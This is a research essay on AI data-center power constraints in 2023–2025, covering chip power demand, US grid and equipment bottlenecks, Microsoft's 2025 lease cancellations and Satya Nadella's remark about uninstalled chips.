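Chip sales provide a better check for 2025. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell accelerators outside China by October. At 2,900 watts each, those need almost 9 gigawatts, not counting the last two months of the year, Nvidia's older chips or other companies' chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need 30 gigawatts. Subtracting the 9 gigawatts that AI 2027 gives for all AI data centers in 2024 leaves an upper limit of 21 for 2025. The likely range is therefore 9 to 21 gigawatts, most of it well below the ceiling of 26.

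Each year's estimate is still uncertain by about a factor of two, which is also the usual width of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. That database counts chips that are ready to install, and some delivered in December would not have needed power until 2026. Even so, the new power that AI chips required each year had at least doubled in two years, and had probably grown about fivefold.

### How much capacity did American data centers add?

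No source splits each year's chips neatly by country. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) includes a scenario, based on forecast chip sales, in which the United States gets 207 of the 325 gigawatts that the world adds between 2023 and 2033. If that 64 percent share held in each year, chips bound for American sites needed roughly 1 to 3 gigawatts in 2023 and 6 to 13 in 2025.

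The most consistent count of new supply comes from CBRE, a commercial real-estate company. It covers space for lease in eight main American markets, including Northern Virginia, Dallas and Phoenix, but leaves out the sites that hyperscalers build for themselves. Supply in those markets grew by 26 percent in 2023 to 5,174 megawatts, an addition of a little over 1 gigawatt, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Pricing Nears Record Highs* (2024). In 2025 it grew by 36 percent to 9,432 megawatts, an addition of about 2.5 gigawatts, according to CBRE's *Fast-Growing North American Data Center Market Set Records in 2025* (2026). The amount added per year more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while packaging capacity grew sixfold.

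451 Research, a group within S&P Global, uses a broader measure that counts grid power for hyperscale, leased and cryptocurrency-mining data centers. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that this total rose 25 percent in 2025, to 64.4 gigawatts, so utilities supplied about 13 gigawatts more than a year earlier. The total had nearly tripled since 2020, which implies an average increase of around 7 gigawatts a year from 2021 to 2024. That average is the closest thing to a national figure for 2023. BloombergNEF gives a lower figure for recent growth and estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of data centers in a year.

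In 2023, the new AI chips would have needed less than half of the new capacity. By 2025, they needed somewhere between half and all of the new capacity, and ordinary cloud servers and cryptocurrency miners were competing for the same power.

The ranges overlap, so this comparison can't show that the country ran out of sites in 2025. Even total American data-center capacity is uncertain. ABI Research's *Top 25 Largest Data Center Companies in the U.S* (2026) puts it at 17.2 gigawatts for 2025, counting only the load of the IT equipment. BloombergNEF's figure is more than 47 gigawatts, which Utility Dive reported was 16 percent, or about 6.5 gigawatts, above its own forecast. That difference is as large as the low estimate for all the AI chips that went to American sites that year. Smith and colleagues, who exclude cryptocurrency, estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024,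 an average draw of 22 gigawatts. Much of the spread reflects differences in what each group counts.

### Why supply responded so slowly

Planning for data centers that opened in 2025 often began before ChatGPT was released. BloombergNEF estimates that hyperscalers take 5.3 years to develop a site, including 3 years before construction starts, while other developers take 8.4 years, including 5.7 before construction. Most of the development time, and nearly all of the difference between the two groups, therefore comes before construction. On the hyperscalers' timeline, a company that started looking for land when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 would open its site in early 2028.

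BloombergNEF finds that these timelines are shortening, and the fastest builders finish well ahead of them. Dylan Patel cites an Amazon data center that took eight months to build once the land, permits and power were in place. Deloitte estimates that a data center takes one to two years to build and notes that most new power capacity takes longer.

Utilities had also planned for American electricity demand to keep growing slowly. In 2022, forecasters expected 23 gigawatts of new load over the following five years. The five-year forecast rose to 39 gigawatts by late 2023 and to 67 a year later, according to federal data that the consultancy Grid Strategies analyzed and Canary Media reported. A utility working from the 2022 forecast had no reason to order the lines and transformers that its customers would want in 2025.

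**The connection queue.** A developer who wants a large supply applies to the local utility, whose engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load and what must be added. Applying costs little compared with building, so developers file more requests than they will use. S&P Global (2025) reported that the utility AEP had requests for 190 gigawatts in its queue in late 2025 but firm commitments for only 24. Every request takes up engineers' time, and a serious project may wait behind several speculative ones. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, counted 241 gigawatts of disclosed American projects at the end of 2025, a third of which were under active development. Developers announced half as much new capacity in the fourth quarter as in the third, partly because of constraints in these queues.

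The wait is long when the study finds that the site needs a new high-voltage line. Deloitte reports that transmission for renewable power can take more than a decade to build. Each line crosses many owners' land, and a single refusal or lawsuit may hold it up. Local opposition also blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of data-center projects in 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count that S&P Global cites.

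**Transformers and switchgear.** Shortages of electrical equipment began before the shortage of electricity that Musk and others were predicting. CBRE's *2024 Global Data Center Investor Intentions Survey* found that late transformers and circuit breakers, along with limits on power distribution, had lengthened construction in 2023. In March 2024 CBRE added generators and chillers to the equipment causing delays. AI made the equipment harder to supply because it concentrates so much load in each rack. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027 and warns of strain on the suppliers of transformers and power electronics.

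**Gas turbines.** A company that doesn't want to wait for a grid connection can build its own gas plant, but then it has to wait for turbines. Data-center orders for turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, according to IEA figures in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power*, also citing the IEA, reported that worldwide orders for new gas plants of every kind reached 130 gigawatts, a 25-year high. Deloitte expects projects that haven't already ordered a turbine to wait until the 2030s. According to Dylan Patel, Google was paying deposits in early 2026 on turbines for 2028 and 2029. By comparison, TSMC waited three to six months for its packaging tools in 2023.

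**Construction labor.** The evidence on worker shortages is thinner and later. In October 2026, The Week (2026), citing a Utility Dive report, listed them among the troubles of several billion-dollar projects, along with turbines, grid limits, permits and local opposition. It is hard to tell from that report how much worker shortages had slowed construction a year earlier. In CIO Dive's coverage of the end of 2025, an industry source still named power and electrical equipment as the main cause of delay.

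PJM runs the largest electricity market in the United States, which stretches from the mid-Atlantic coast to the Midwest and includes Northern Virginia. It pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. Canary Media reported that those payments rose from $2.2 billion in the 2023 auction to $14.7 billion in 2024 and $16.1 billion in 2025. The auctions buy capacity for the future and rely on forecasts of data-center demand, so the 2024 jump is good evidence that people expected a shortage of generation but weaker evidence that one had arrived.

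### A gigawatt at one address

If a company spreads a gigawatt of new capacity over ten 100-megawatt sites, each site may be able to use spare capacity on existing lines and substations. A single site has to draw the whole gigawatt through one part of the grid, which almost certainly doesn't have that much to spare. xAI had this problem at a much smaller scale in Memphis, where the nearby substation could spare only 8 megawatts and the company needed a new substation to get its first 150.

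A gigawatt campus thus tends to need the things that take longest to build. CIO Dive's source named new or upgraded transmission lines and new generation as the additions that can "drastically" change a project's timing. Rowan Digital Infrastructure, which develops sites for hyperscalers, looks for places that need no new lines. Its chief executive, Charley Daitch, told S&P Global that communities mostly accept data centers but object to transmission lines running behind their houses. Developers have many sites to choose from that need no new lines for a 100-megawatt project, but few for a 1,000-megawatt one.

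Larger campuses are also harder to run. Thousands of accelerators working on one training job start and pause together, so their total power draw can swing sharply within moments. S&P Global's analysts call such loads "volatile" and "spiky" and recommend batteries to smooth them. A grid can absorb a swing of a few tens of megawatts more easily than one of several hundred at the same point. The grid operator must also be ready for the whole campus to disconnect at once.

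Many of the companies attempting this had little experience. BloombergNEF compared each of the 100 largest American projects with the biggest site its developer had previously completed. By the end of 2025 the median project was 8.7 times larger. Companies that had never built a data center owned 52 of the 100 projects, totaling 87 gigawatts.

AI companies accepted these difficulties because training a large model works best when the accelerators are close enough together to exchange data quickly. When asked in 2024 whether several sites could share the work, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a big question." Clusters kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the leading data centers of mid-2024 had the computing power of 100,000 H100s and that xAI's Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million in 2026. BloombergNEF considered a one-gigawatt project large in mid-2025,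 an analyst there told Utility Dive, and a year later it was tracking more than 70 projects of at least that size.

The power shortage is a little less severe than the announced sizes suggest. The largest campuses, such as Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater, open in stages and don't need their full supply at first. But a utility still has to decide early whether it will be able to deliver the rest.

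### Warnings while chips were still short

Reports of power delays go back to the worst months of the chip shortage. A CBRE study of the first half of 2023, which the real-estate publisher IREI summarized, found that a lack of readily available power and long waits for electrical equipment were already delaying construction. Only 0.94 percent of Northern Virginia's leased capacity was vacant. CBRE's *North American Data Center Construction Rises 25% to Record High* (2023) also mentioned concerns about power that September, the same month Mark Liu said TSMC could meet 80 percent of demand for its packaging.

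CBRE was describing conditions at the time, and there is little reason to doubt its account. Power was scarce in the busiest markets, but it was not the main limit on AI because AI companies still lacked the chips to fill more buildings.

In early 2024, Elon Musk told the Bosch Connected World conference that transformers would run short first, then electricity. New Atlas' *Elon Musk* reprints his remarks, lightly edited. Musk was partly describing the present when he joked that AI companies were running out of electrical transformers to run transformers, the design behind most large language models. He expected that "next year," in 2025, companies would be unable to power all their chips.

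Musk gave a similar sequence, with looser timing, on April 8, 2024, in a live conversation with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. (The fund's page for the episode, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Elon Musk*, confirms the date.) He said chips had been the constraint in 2023, the industry was starting to shift to a transformer shortage in 2024, and electricity would become the limit in a year or two, or "certainly three." The Reuters story that BusinessLIVE (2024) carried presented the electricity limit as already in effect, reporting Musk as saying that AI "was constrained by the availability of electricity."

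The same story reported that a shortage of advanced chips was holding up Grok 2, xAI's next model. Musk himself said xAI was trying to get enough GPUs "online" to finish training in May, using about 20,000 H100s, which could include delays in installing chips as well as in buying them. Either way, xAI was still short of working accelerators when Musk was predicting an electricity shortage.

Zuckerberg's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis) appeared ten days later. He thought the GPU shortage was easing and that companies would run into energy constraints before further spending stopped being worthwhile. He based this forecast mostly on lead times. Permits for power plants and transmission lines involve many regulators and take years, whatever a company is willing to pay. Most data centers at the time drew 50 to 100 megawatts, and a big one perhaps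 150. Nobody had built a one-gigawatt data center, and he didn't expect anyone to do so in 2025.

Asked in the interview what Meta could not afford, Zuckerberg replied that with more energy "we would probably build out bigger clusters than we currently can." This is the strongest first-hand statement from spring 2024 that power was already limiting an AI company, but it applies only to clusters several times larger than Meta's two largest training clusters, which had 22,000 to 24,000 GPUs each. At 1.45 kilowatts per GPU, a cluster of that size needed about 35 megawatts, well within what one ordinary data center could supply. Meta could also have used more chips, because its existing GPUs were fully occupied with training its largest Llama 3 model.

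### When the shortage became real

Data-center landlords still seemed to be responding to demand in 2024. The capacity they had under construction in CBRE's eight markets rose from 3,078 megawatts at the end of 2023 to 6,350 a year later. In 2025 it fell to 5,994 megawatts, the first decline since 2020, even though demand was stronger than ever. CBRE attributes the fall to slow permits, zoning and the difficulty of finding enough power. Customers took up 2,498 megawatts during 2025, almost exactly what landlords added.

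Data-center vacancy fell from 3.7 percent at the end of 2023 to 1.6 percent by August 2025 and 1.4 percent by December. In August, CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2025* (2025) described AI companies and hyperscalers as racing to secure power years before delivery. Some of the space still vacant in December would have been too small, too scattered or too poorly cooled for a large AI cluster.

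CBRE's average asking rent rose by 18.6 percent in 2023 but by only 6.5 percent in 2025, whereas a worsening shortage should have made it rise faster. The average may not reflect the deals that mattered, because it covers asking rents for space on the market, from 250 kilowatts upward. A company that needs 200 megawatts negotiates for a building before it is built, and landlords had already leased 83 percent of the capacity under construction in 2023. The slower rise in rents is still a reason not to describe 2025 as a sudden break.

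More direct evidence of the shortage came later in the year, when Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that two large data centers in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty for years while they waited for electricity.

Yet at the World Economic Forum that same month, Musk was still predicting that the industry would make more chips than it could turn on, "maybe even later this year." By his own estimate, the electricity shortage he had forecast for 2025 was about a year late. He was talking about total chip production, though, and powered sites can be impossible to find in Virginia or Santa Clara while others are available elsewhere.

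The evidence indicates that the main American markets had a real shortage of powered sites from about mid-2025. Before then, AI executives' comments about electricity were mostly about larger clusters they hoped to build later.

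## What do Microsoft's data-center lease cancellations of 2025 show?

In early 2025, Microsoft, the biggest data-center tenant, began giving up capacity while telling investors that it was short of data centers. Powered sites ran short in the main American markets a few months later. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025) estimates that the company had accounted for more than 60 percent of new data-center leasing from the start of 2023 to mid-2024. Shares in Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy fell when news of the cancellations broke, according to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025). Investors had reason to worry, because the cancellations made it appear that Microsoft was not short of data centers.

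### From Wisconsin to Ohio

The first public sign came in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft was building a $3.3 billion campus. In January 2025 it stopped early work on two tracts, of 115 and 791 acres, but kept building the first phase nearby. A spokesperson said the company was evaluating "scope and recent changes in technology" that might alter the buildings' design, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*. Work on the expansion land restarted, but by March 21 Microsoft had stopped it again, this time without giving a reason, according to WPR's *Microsoft Halts Work On Future Phases of Wisconsin Data Centers* (2025).

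On January 21, Microsoft also gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. It kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, but OpenAI could now build elsewhere. The same day, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion building program starting in Texas.

On February 21, 2025, three analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had cancelled US leases totaling "a couple of hundred" megawatts with at least two landlords. They said Microsoft was also turning fewer preliminary agreements, called statements of qualifications, into leases, and had moved a considerable part of its international spending to the United States. DCD's *Microsoft cancels 200MW of AI data center leases* (2025) reports these claims. Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases* adds that Microsoft had dropped several deals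 of more than 100 megawatts each, let letters of intent for over a gigawatt expire, and abandoned at least five parcels of land.

TD Cowen's second major note, on March 26, raised the total to more than 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe. A week later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025) listed halted talks or delayed projects in Indonesia, the UK, Australia, Illinois, North Dakota and Wisconsin. In the second week of April, Microsoft confirmed that it was halting a $1 billion project in Licking County, Ohio, and would reserve two of the three sites for farming (O'Brien, *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*, 2025).

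### Two gigawatts of what?

In a note quoted in Keegan's *Microsoft cancels 2 gigawatts' worth of data centers, analysts say*, TD Cowen said that over the previous six months Microsoft had walked away from 2 gigawatts of capacity "that was in process to be leased". Many headlines described this more broadly as the cancellation of 2 gigawatts of data centers. TD Cowen also said that Microsoft had deferred and cancelled some existing leases in the past month, but the quoted passage does not include their size.

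The six months also went back to about late September 2024, so they probably included much of what TD Cowen had already reported in February, such as the expired letters of intent. Adding the two notes together would therefore count some capacity twice.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported a larger retreat, in which Microsoft had dropped well over 2 gigawatts of unsigned, non-binding agreements and frozen all new leasing. They also reported that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction, which the headlines had missed. In November, *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) put the total paused at more than 3.5 gigawatts.

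| What Microsoft dropped or paused | Reported size | Expected opening | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed American leases | "A couple of hundred" MW | Not given | DCD |
| Leases still under negotiation | Over 2 GW | 2027 or later | Keegan; Patel and colleagues |
| Its own construction projects | 1.5 GW | 2025 and 2026 | Patel and colleagues |
| All paused capacity | Over 3.5 GW | By 2028 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |

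The signed leases that Microsoft reportedly cancelled, a couple of hundred megawatts, were a small part of its commitments. Patel and colleagues estimate that it still had about 5 gigawatts under binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028, so the cancelled capacity was around 4 percent of that. Microsoft's quarterly filing (2025) also disclosed $99.2 billion of leases, mainly for data centers, that it had signed but that had not begun by March 31. That balance can't confirm or refute the cancellations, because it also changes whenever Microsoft signs a new lease or a signed one begins.

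### What landlords can and cannot know

TD Cowen based its notes on channel checks, in which analysts question a company's suppliers, landlords and customers to infer what the company is doing. A landlord knows whether Microsoft has signed, cancelled or stopped negotiating, and often who takes the space next. If several landlords independently describe the same pullback, it probably happened.

Other evidence supports the basic claim. On December 17, two months before TD Cowen's note, SemiAnalysis told its clients that Microsoft had exited several leasing contracts. In April, Microsoft's head of cloud operations, Noelle Walsh, wrote that the company was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects." But CoreWeave, a cloud company whose largest customer was Microsoft, denied in March that it had seen any contract cancellations (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center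 leases in US and Europe*).

Channel checks are less reliable for totals. A company that needs 200 megawatts may negotiate with three landlords and sign with one, and an analyst who interviews the other two will hear of 400 lost megawatts. Patel and colleagues report that Microsoft was in talks with virtually every vendor in mid-2024, so Microsoft may never have meant to use some of the 2 gigawatts. Outsiders could not easily check because TD Cowen did not specify which leases Microsoft was cancelling (Bisnow, *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*).

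Landlords know even less about a tenant's reasons. TD Cowen's analysts said they could not tell whether Microsoft had delayed the preliminary agreements or ended them, and they wanted more detail on why it was pulling back. They first thought Microsoft might have too much capacity, although they already suspected a link to OpenAI. By Monday, February 24, they were stressing OpenAI's move to other suppliers and calling the effect on demand for leased data centers "net neutral."

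In March the analysts reported that Google was taking over capacity Microsoft had given up abroad, and that Meta was doing the same in the United States. Landlords are well placed to know who takes over their space, and SemiAnalysis also found that competitors had taken the sites.

### Microsoft's $80 billion answer

Microsoft declined to comment on the February note. It said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas, but would keep growing in all regions and still planned to spend more than $80 billion in the fiscal year ending that June. When the March note appeared, Microsoft repeated this statement word for word, according to DCD's *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen* (2025).

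Microsoft's statement is compatible with everything TD Cowen reported. Only about half of the company's cloud and AI spending in the first quarter of 2025 went to long-lived assets such as buildings, and most of the rest went to servers. A lease on a building due to open in 2027 would have added little to spending in the year to June 2025, so Microsoft could cancel it and still spend $80 billion that year.

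Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, thought the pullback looked like "business as usual" for a company of Microsoft's size, and noted that Microsoft had never signed many of the leases. His explanation is reasonable for the first 200 megawatts, but it fits less well with the construction projects that Microsoft froze after buying land and securing power.

### A surplus that existed only in the forecast

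TD Cowen's March note still attributed the cancellations to "datacenter oversupply relative to the current demand forecast." This referred to an excess over forecast demand. Microsoft did not have empty data centers in early 2025, and in January its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had described the company as short of power and space.

A company can be short of capacity in 2025 and still have ordered too much for 2027. Hood told analysts on April 30 that it can take five to seven years from buying land to finishing a data center (Microsoft, 2025). Most of the leases Microsoft was dropping would not have added space until 2027 or later.

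This explanation does not cover the 1.5 gigawatts of construction, which Microsoft had planned to open in 2025 and 2026. According to Hood, Microsoft had hoped to bring supply and demand into balance by the end of June 2025. If managers expected the shortage to end within months, they could reasonably have slowed construction of buildings due after that. On the April call, Hood withdrew the forecast because demand was growing slightly faster than new capacity, and said that some AI services would remain short of capacity beyond June.

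In February, Nadella had also predicted an industry-wide "overbuild" of AI infrastructure and said that Microsoft would lease a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, presumably at better prices. The surplus explanation therefore fits Microsoft's expectations fairly well, but it describes the market poorly because Google and Meta wanted the same space.

### OpenAI turns to Oracle

TD Cowen's main explanation in March was that Microsoft had decided not to support additional OpenAI training work. Microsoft had based its leasing on a forecast that included this work. Large training sites are hard to reuse for ordinary cloud customers, who often need servers close to their users, so without OpenAI's growth some of the planned capacity would have been in the wrong places.

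Nadella later confirmed much of this. Asked about the pause on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said Microsoft "didn't want to just be a hoster for one company." Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that if Microsoft had taken all of OpenAI's contracts, OpenAI would eventually have provided nearly half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

It is harder to tell which company pulled away first. New leasing had stopped after the second quarter of 2024, long before the contract changed in January 2025. But Computer Weekly's *Microsoft's 'fraying relationship' with OpenAI blamed for datacentre expansion plan rollback* (2025) quotes a January note from TD Cowen saying that OpenAI's leaders had also complained that Microsoft was too slow to meet their needs. Microsoft may have become unwilling to build for OpenAI while OpenAI was losing patience with Microsoft.

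Electricity probably contributed to that impatience. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Microsoft originally planned to host Stargate in Mount Pleasant, but could not get enough transmission capacity for the full 1.5-gigawatt expansion until at least mid-2027. They expected Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, to pass 1 gigawatt a year earlier. They blame Microsoft's planning and slow construction. Abilene is evidence that a developer could get a large supply sooner by choosing another site. Still, a slow grid connection may have contributed to Microsoft losing its largest customer, which left it with less reason to expand.

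### Late buildings as a way out of a lease

TD Cowen also reported that Microsoft had cited delays in power and facilities when it cancelled the American leases. Redmondmag's *Analysts Warn of AI Cooling with Microsoft Cancellation of AI Datacenter Leases* (2025) adds that Microsoft treated the delays as a breach of contract. De Sa-Mota (2025), in *AI Daily*, writes that the analysts tied the cancellations to late equipment and power, which had pushed buildings past their agreed opening dates.

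TD Cowen compared this to a tactic Meta used in 2022 to leave leases it no longer wanted after cutting its metaverse plans. A tenant normally can't cancel a signed lease because its forecast has changed, but if the landlord misses the delivery date, the contract may let the tenant leave without paying for years of unwanted space. A cancellation that looks like a result of the shortage of powered sites described in the previous section may therefore reflect a changed forecast instead.

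Both accounts can be true. Delays are a more convincing excuse for cancelling a lease if the building really is late, so the cancellations are some evidence that landlords were missing their dates. They are weaker evidence that the delays made Microsoft leave. Vacant space was scarce, so a tenant that gave up a late building would struggle to find another one sooner, and a company that badly needed the space would usually have waited or demanded compensation.

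There are exceptions. Microsoft might have had a specific deadline or another building available in a better location. De Sa-Mota reports that Microsoft was still looking for more space in markets where it already ran data centers.

Landlords' delays can explain only the cancellations of signed leases. Landlords had no role in Microsoft's own projects, many of which, according to Patel and colleagues, had secured energy and every necessary approval. Those sites showed little progress because Microsoft had stopped putting up building shells and had delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment.

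### Different places and different buildings

Microsoft explained the cancellations as a change in how it wanted to build. On the April call, Nadella said the company did not want one big data center in one region when its customers were all over the world. He also said it needed power "in specific places," and Hood clarified that by power he meant data-center space.

In November Nadella gave another reason. Nvidia was releasing new generations of accelerators faster, and each needed different cooling and more power per rack. He did not want to build several gigawatts of data centers around one generation and then spend four or five years depreciating them. The Mount Pleasant pause fits this account, because Microsoft had cited changes in technology and building design in January, before TD Cowen published anything. Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* (2026) says that work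 on the second phase resumed on November 1, 2025, and that the company now expects to finish it in early 2028.

The argument about location is less convincing. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Microsoft withdrew from markets including Phoenix, Chicago, the UK, the Nordic countries, Australia, Japan and India. Some of these are large cloud markets close to many of the customers Nadella said he wanted to serve. TD Cowen also found spending moving from abroad to the United States, which would not correct a fleet already too concentrated there. Microsoft may have been selective within each market, but if it had only been moving its projects, it would have signed new leases in the places it preferred, and SemiAnalysis saw no new leasing.

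Microsoft probably acted on a combination of these motives. It no longer wanted to build as much for OpenAI, expected its own shortage to end soon, and saw advantages in waiting for new chip designs. Late delivery then allowed it to exit a few signed leases. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are more critical, concluding that Microsoft badly underestimated demand from other customers. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and had promoted its early warning about the pause, so it had some incentive to make the mistake look large, but Microsoft's later behavior supports the firm's conclusion.

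### Back in the market by November

By the November interview, Microsoft had signed deals with Iris Energy, Nebius and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out accelerators. Asked why Microsoft was renting capacity after giving up so much of its own, Nadella said that it would rent GPUs where "we need capacity and someone else has that." The value of Microsoft's leases signed but not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $329.1 billion a year later, according to BTW Media (2026). Some of those leases still depend on contract conditions, and start dates run as late as fiscal 2033, so the total gives little indication of how soon Microsoft will get the space.

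Microsoft's lease cancellations provide only slight evidence that electricity was limiting data-center building. Delays affected perhaps 200 megawatts of leases, and a slow transmission upgrade made Mount Pleasant less useful to OpenAI. But most of the reduction came because Microsoft changed its forecast of how much capacity it would need, and one company's forecast is not enough to determine whether the country had enough sites with power. The cancellations would have been good evidence against a power limit if the space had stood empty, but Google and Meta took it over.

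The episode complicates Microsoft's later complaints, including Nadella's November remark about chips he could not plug in, because Microsoft itself had stopped building some of the missing sites. At 2,900 watts per accelerator, the 1.5 gigawatts it froze could have run about 500,000 Blackwells, or about 700,000 if the 1.5-gigawatt estimate counts only IT capacity. Some of those buildings were scheduled for 2026 and would not have been ready by November. But at the sites that already had power and permits, Microsoft's decision to stop building was the main limit on capacity.

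## Were AI chips really sitting idle for lack of power?

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's remark about chips he could not plug in became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that AI companies were short of electricity. He made it on BG2, a technology and investing podcast, in an episode published on October 31, 2025. His full answer is less definite than the widely quoted line, and there is no public count of the chips Microsoft had waiting.

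### The question and the answer

The host, the investor Brad Gerstner, had just noted that Microsoft and Google both said their cloud businesses would have grown faster with more GPUs. Jensen Huang had told him there was almost no chance of a "compute glut," meaning more computing power than customers want, in the next two to three years. Gerstner asked Nadella and the other guest, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether they agreed. According to the machine transcript of BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella* (2025), Nadella made these points in order:

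1. Nobody can really predict the cycles of supply and demand.
2. Microsoft's biggest issue was power and "the ability to get the builds done fast enough, close to power."
3. A company that fails at this "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" that it can't plug in.
4. "In fact, that is my problem today."
5. Microsoft did not lack chips. It lacked "warm shells to plug into."

The fourth point, unlike the third, is not hypothetical, but "that" could refer to two things. If Nadella meant the chips in inventory, Microsoft had idle accelerators in October 2025. If he meant the slow building work, idle chips were only a risk. The first reading is more natural because he had just mentioned the chips. He did not say how many chips were involved, where they were or how long they had been waiting.

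Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* defines a shell as an empty data-center building with power and water already in place. Nadella was therefore describing a shortage of powered sites. His words "close to power" suggest that electricity was available in some places where Microsoft had no finished building. Microsoft needed faster construction there, not a new power plant.

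Later in the same answer, Nadella also said that he and Altman were short of computing power because they had not been very good at projecting demand. That fits Microsoft's decision to freeze 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction. Altman then predicted that a glut would certainly come, though he could not say when.

Nadella had some reason to stress the shortage of buildings. He was answering a question about oversupply in front of investors, who would find that shortage more reassuring than a surplus of chips. But Amy Hood had given much the same account on Microsoft's earnings call the day before. She said that for the past few years the company had been "short the space or the power" for GPUs and ordinary processors, not really short of the chips themselves.

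On that call Hood also raised Microsoft's planned spending on GPUs and ordinary processors. Microsoft would have had little reason to buy more accelerators if it already had many it didn't expect to use, so its managers probably expected to have room soon. In January 2026, Microsoft reported that it had added nearly a gigawatt of capacity between October and December. A gigawatt could run about 345,000 Blackwells at 2,900 watts each, so if Microsoft had 50,000 waiting at the end of October, they would have needed about 15 percent of the capacity it added that quarter.

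### How the headlines changed it

Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that Microsoft did not have enough electricity to install all the GPUs in its inventory. The headline named electricity as the shortage instead of buildings, and presented the uninstalled chips as a certainty. The article quotes the answer at length, but also mentions OpenAI's call for the government to build 100 gigawatts of generation a year, which would address a shortage of electricity rather than of buildings.

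TechRadar's headline, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, kept Nadella's "may," but the story reported that Microsoft has the chips. Redmondmag's headline, *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs*, changed his "bunch" to a "pile." The columnist guessed that the data centers without power were the ones Microsoft had paused in Wisconsin and Ohio. But regardless of their electricity supply, those projects had no finished buildings because construction had stopped. The columnist did note that Nadella never said how many data centers were affected.

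The hardware site Wccftech changed Nadella's remark most. Zuhair's *Microsoft CEO Doesn’t Want to Buy NVIDIA’s AI GPUs “Beyond One Generation”* put "Lying in the Inventory" in quotation marks, although Nadella did not use those words in his answer. It also called the situation another form of compute glut, although Nadella had said that a glut was not the problem. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* more accurately blamed a lack of suitable data centers with enough power and water, but its headline still called this a power shortage.

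### Looking for the chips in Microsoft's accounts

The inventories line on Microsoft's balance sheet seems the obvious place to look for Nadella's idle chips. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q2* lists $938 million of inventory in June 2025 and $1,059 million at the end of December. The $121 million increase would have bought about 4,000 H100s at their average 2023 price of $30,700.

But inventory, in accounting, mostly means goods that a company plans to sell, such as Microsoft's Xbox consoles. Microsoft buys accelerators for its own data centers, so they belong under property and equipment. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 lists all servers, network equipment and internal software on one line, at a cost of $215.9 billion. It has no separate line for uninstalled servers or unfinished buildings.

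Epoch AI used these property figures to estimate what Microsoft was buying when Nadella spoke. In the second half of 2025, the company's physical assets grew by $68 billion, after subtracting the original cost of equipment it retired. Computing and network equipment made up 57 percent of the growth (about $39 billion), and buildings made up 39 percent. The total includes servers whether they are in a warehouse or in use.

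Unpaid bills are slightly more suggestive of idle chips. Microsoft owed $6.9 billion for property and equipment in June 2025 and $26.7 billion a year later. Epoch AI finds that about $16 billion of the increase came in the second half of 2025, so a lot of equipment probably arrived shortly before the end of the year. Unpaid bills would rise like this if chips were piling up, but also if Microsoft was installing everything promptly and buying more or paying later.

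Microsoft's later comments are about how quickly it puts chips into service. In January 2026, Hood told analysts that the company installs GPUs and other processors as quickly as it can once a facility is finished. Microsoft also began reporting changes in its "dock-to-live" time, which runs from when a GPU arrives at the loading dock to when it enters service. In April, it said that it had cut this time by nearly 20 percent since January in its biggest regions. By July, it put the reduction over the whole fiscal year at nearly 50 percent. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports a further cut of about 20 percent in the next quarter for the GB300, a later Blackwell system.

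Microsoft gave these cuts as percentages and did not say how many days the process takes. Since the company could halve the wait in a year, some of the delay in 2025 must have been avoidable. A lack of finished buildings may have caused part of it, but better installation methods could also have produced the improvement. Construction had also sped up by then, and Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin opened in April 2026, six weeks ahead of schedule.

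These accounts and statements are consistent with a stockpile in October 2025 but do not confirm one. Nadella's remark is still the best evidence that Microsoft had idle chips.

### What a waiting chip costs

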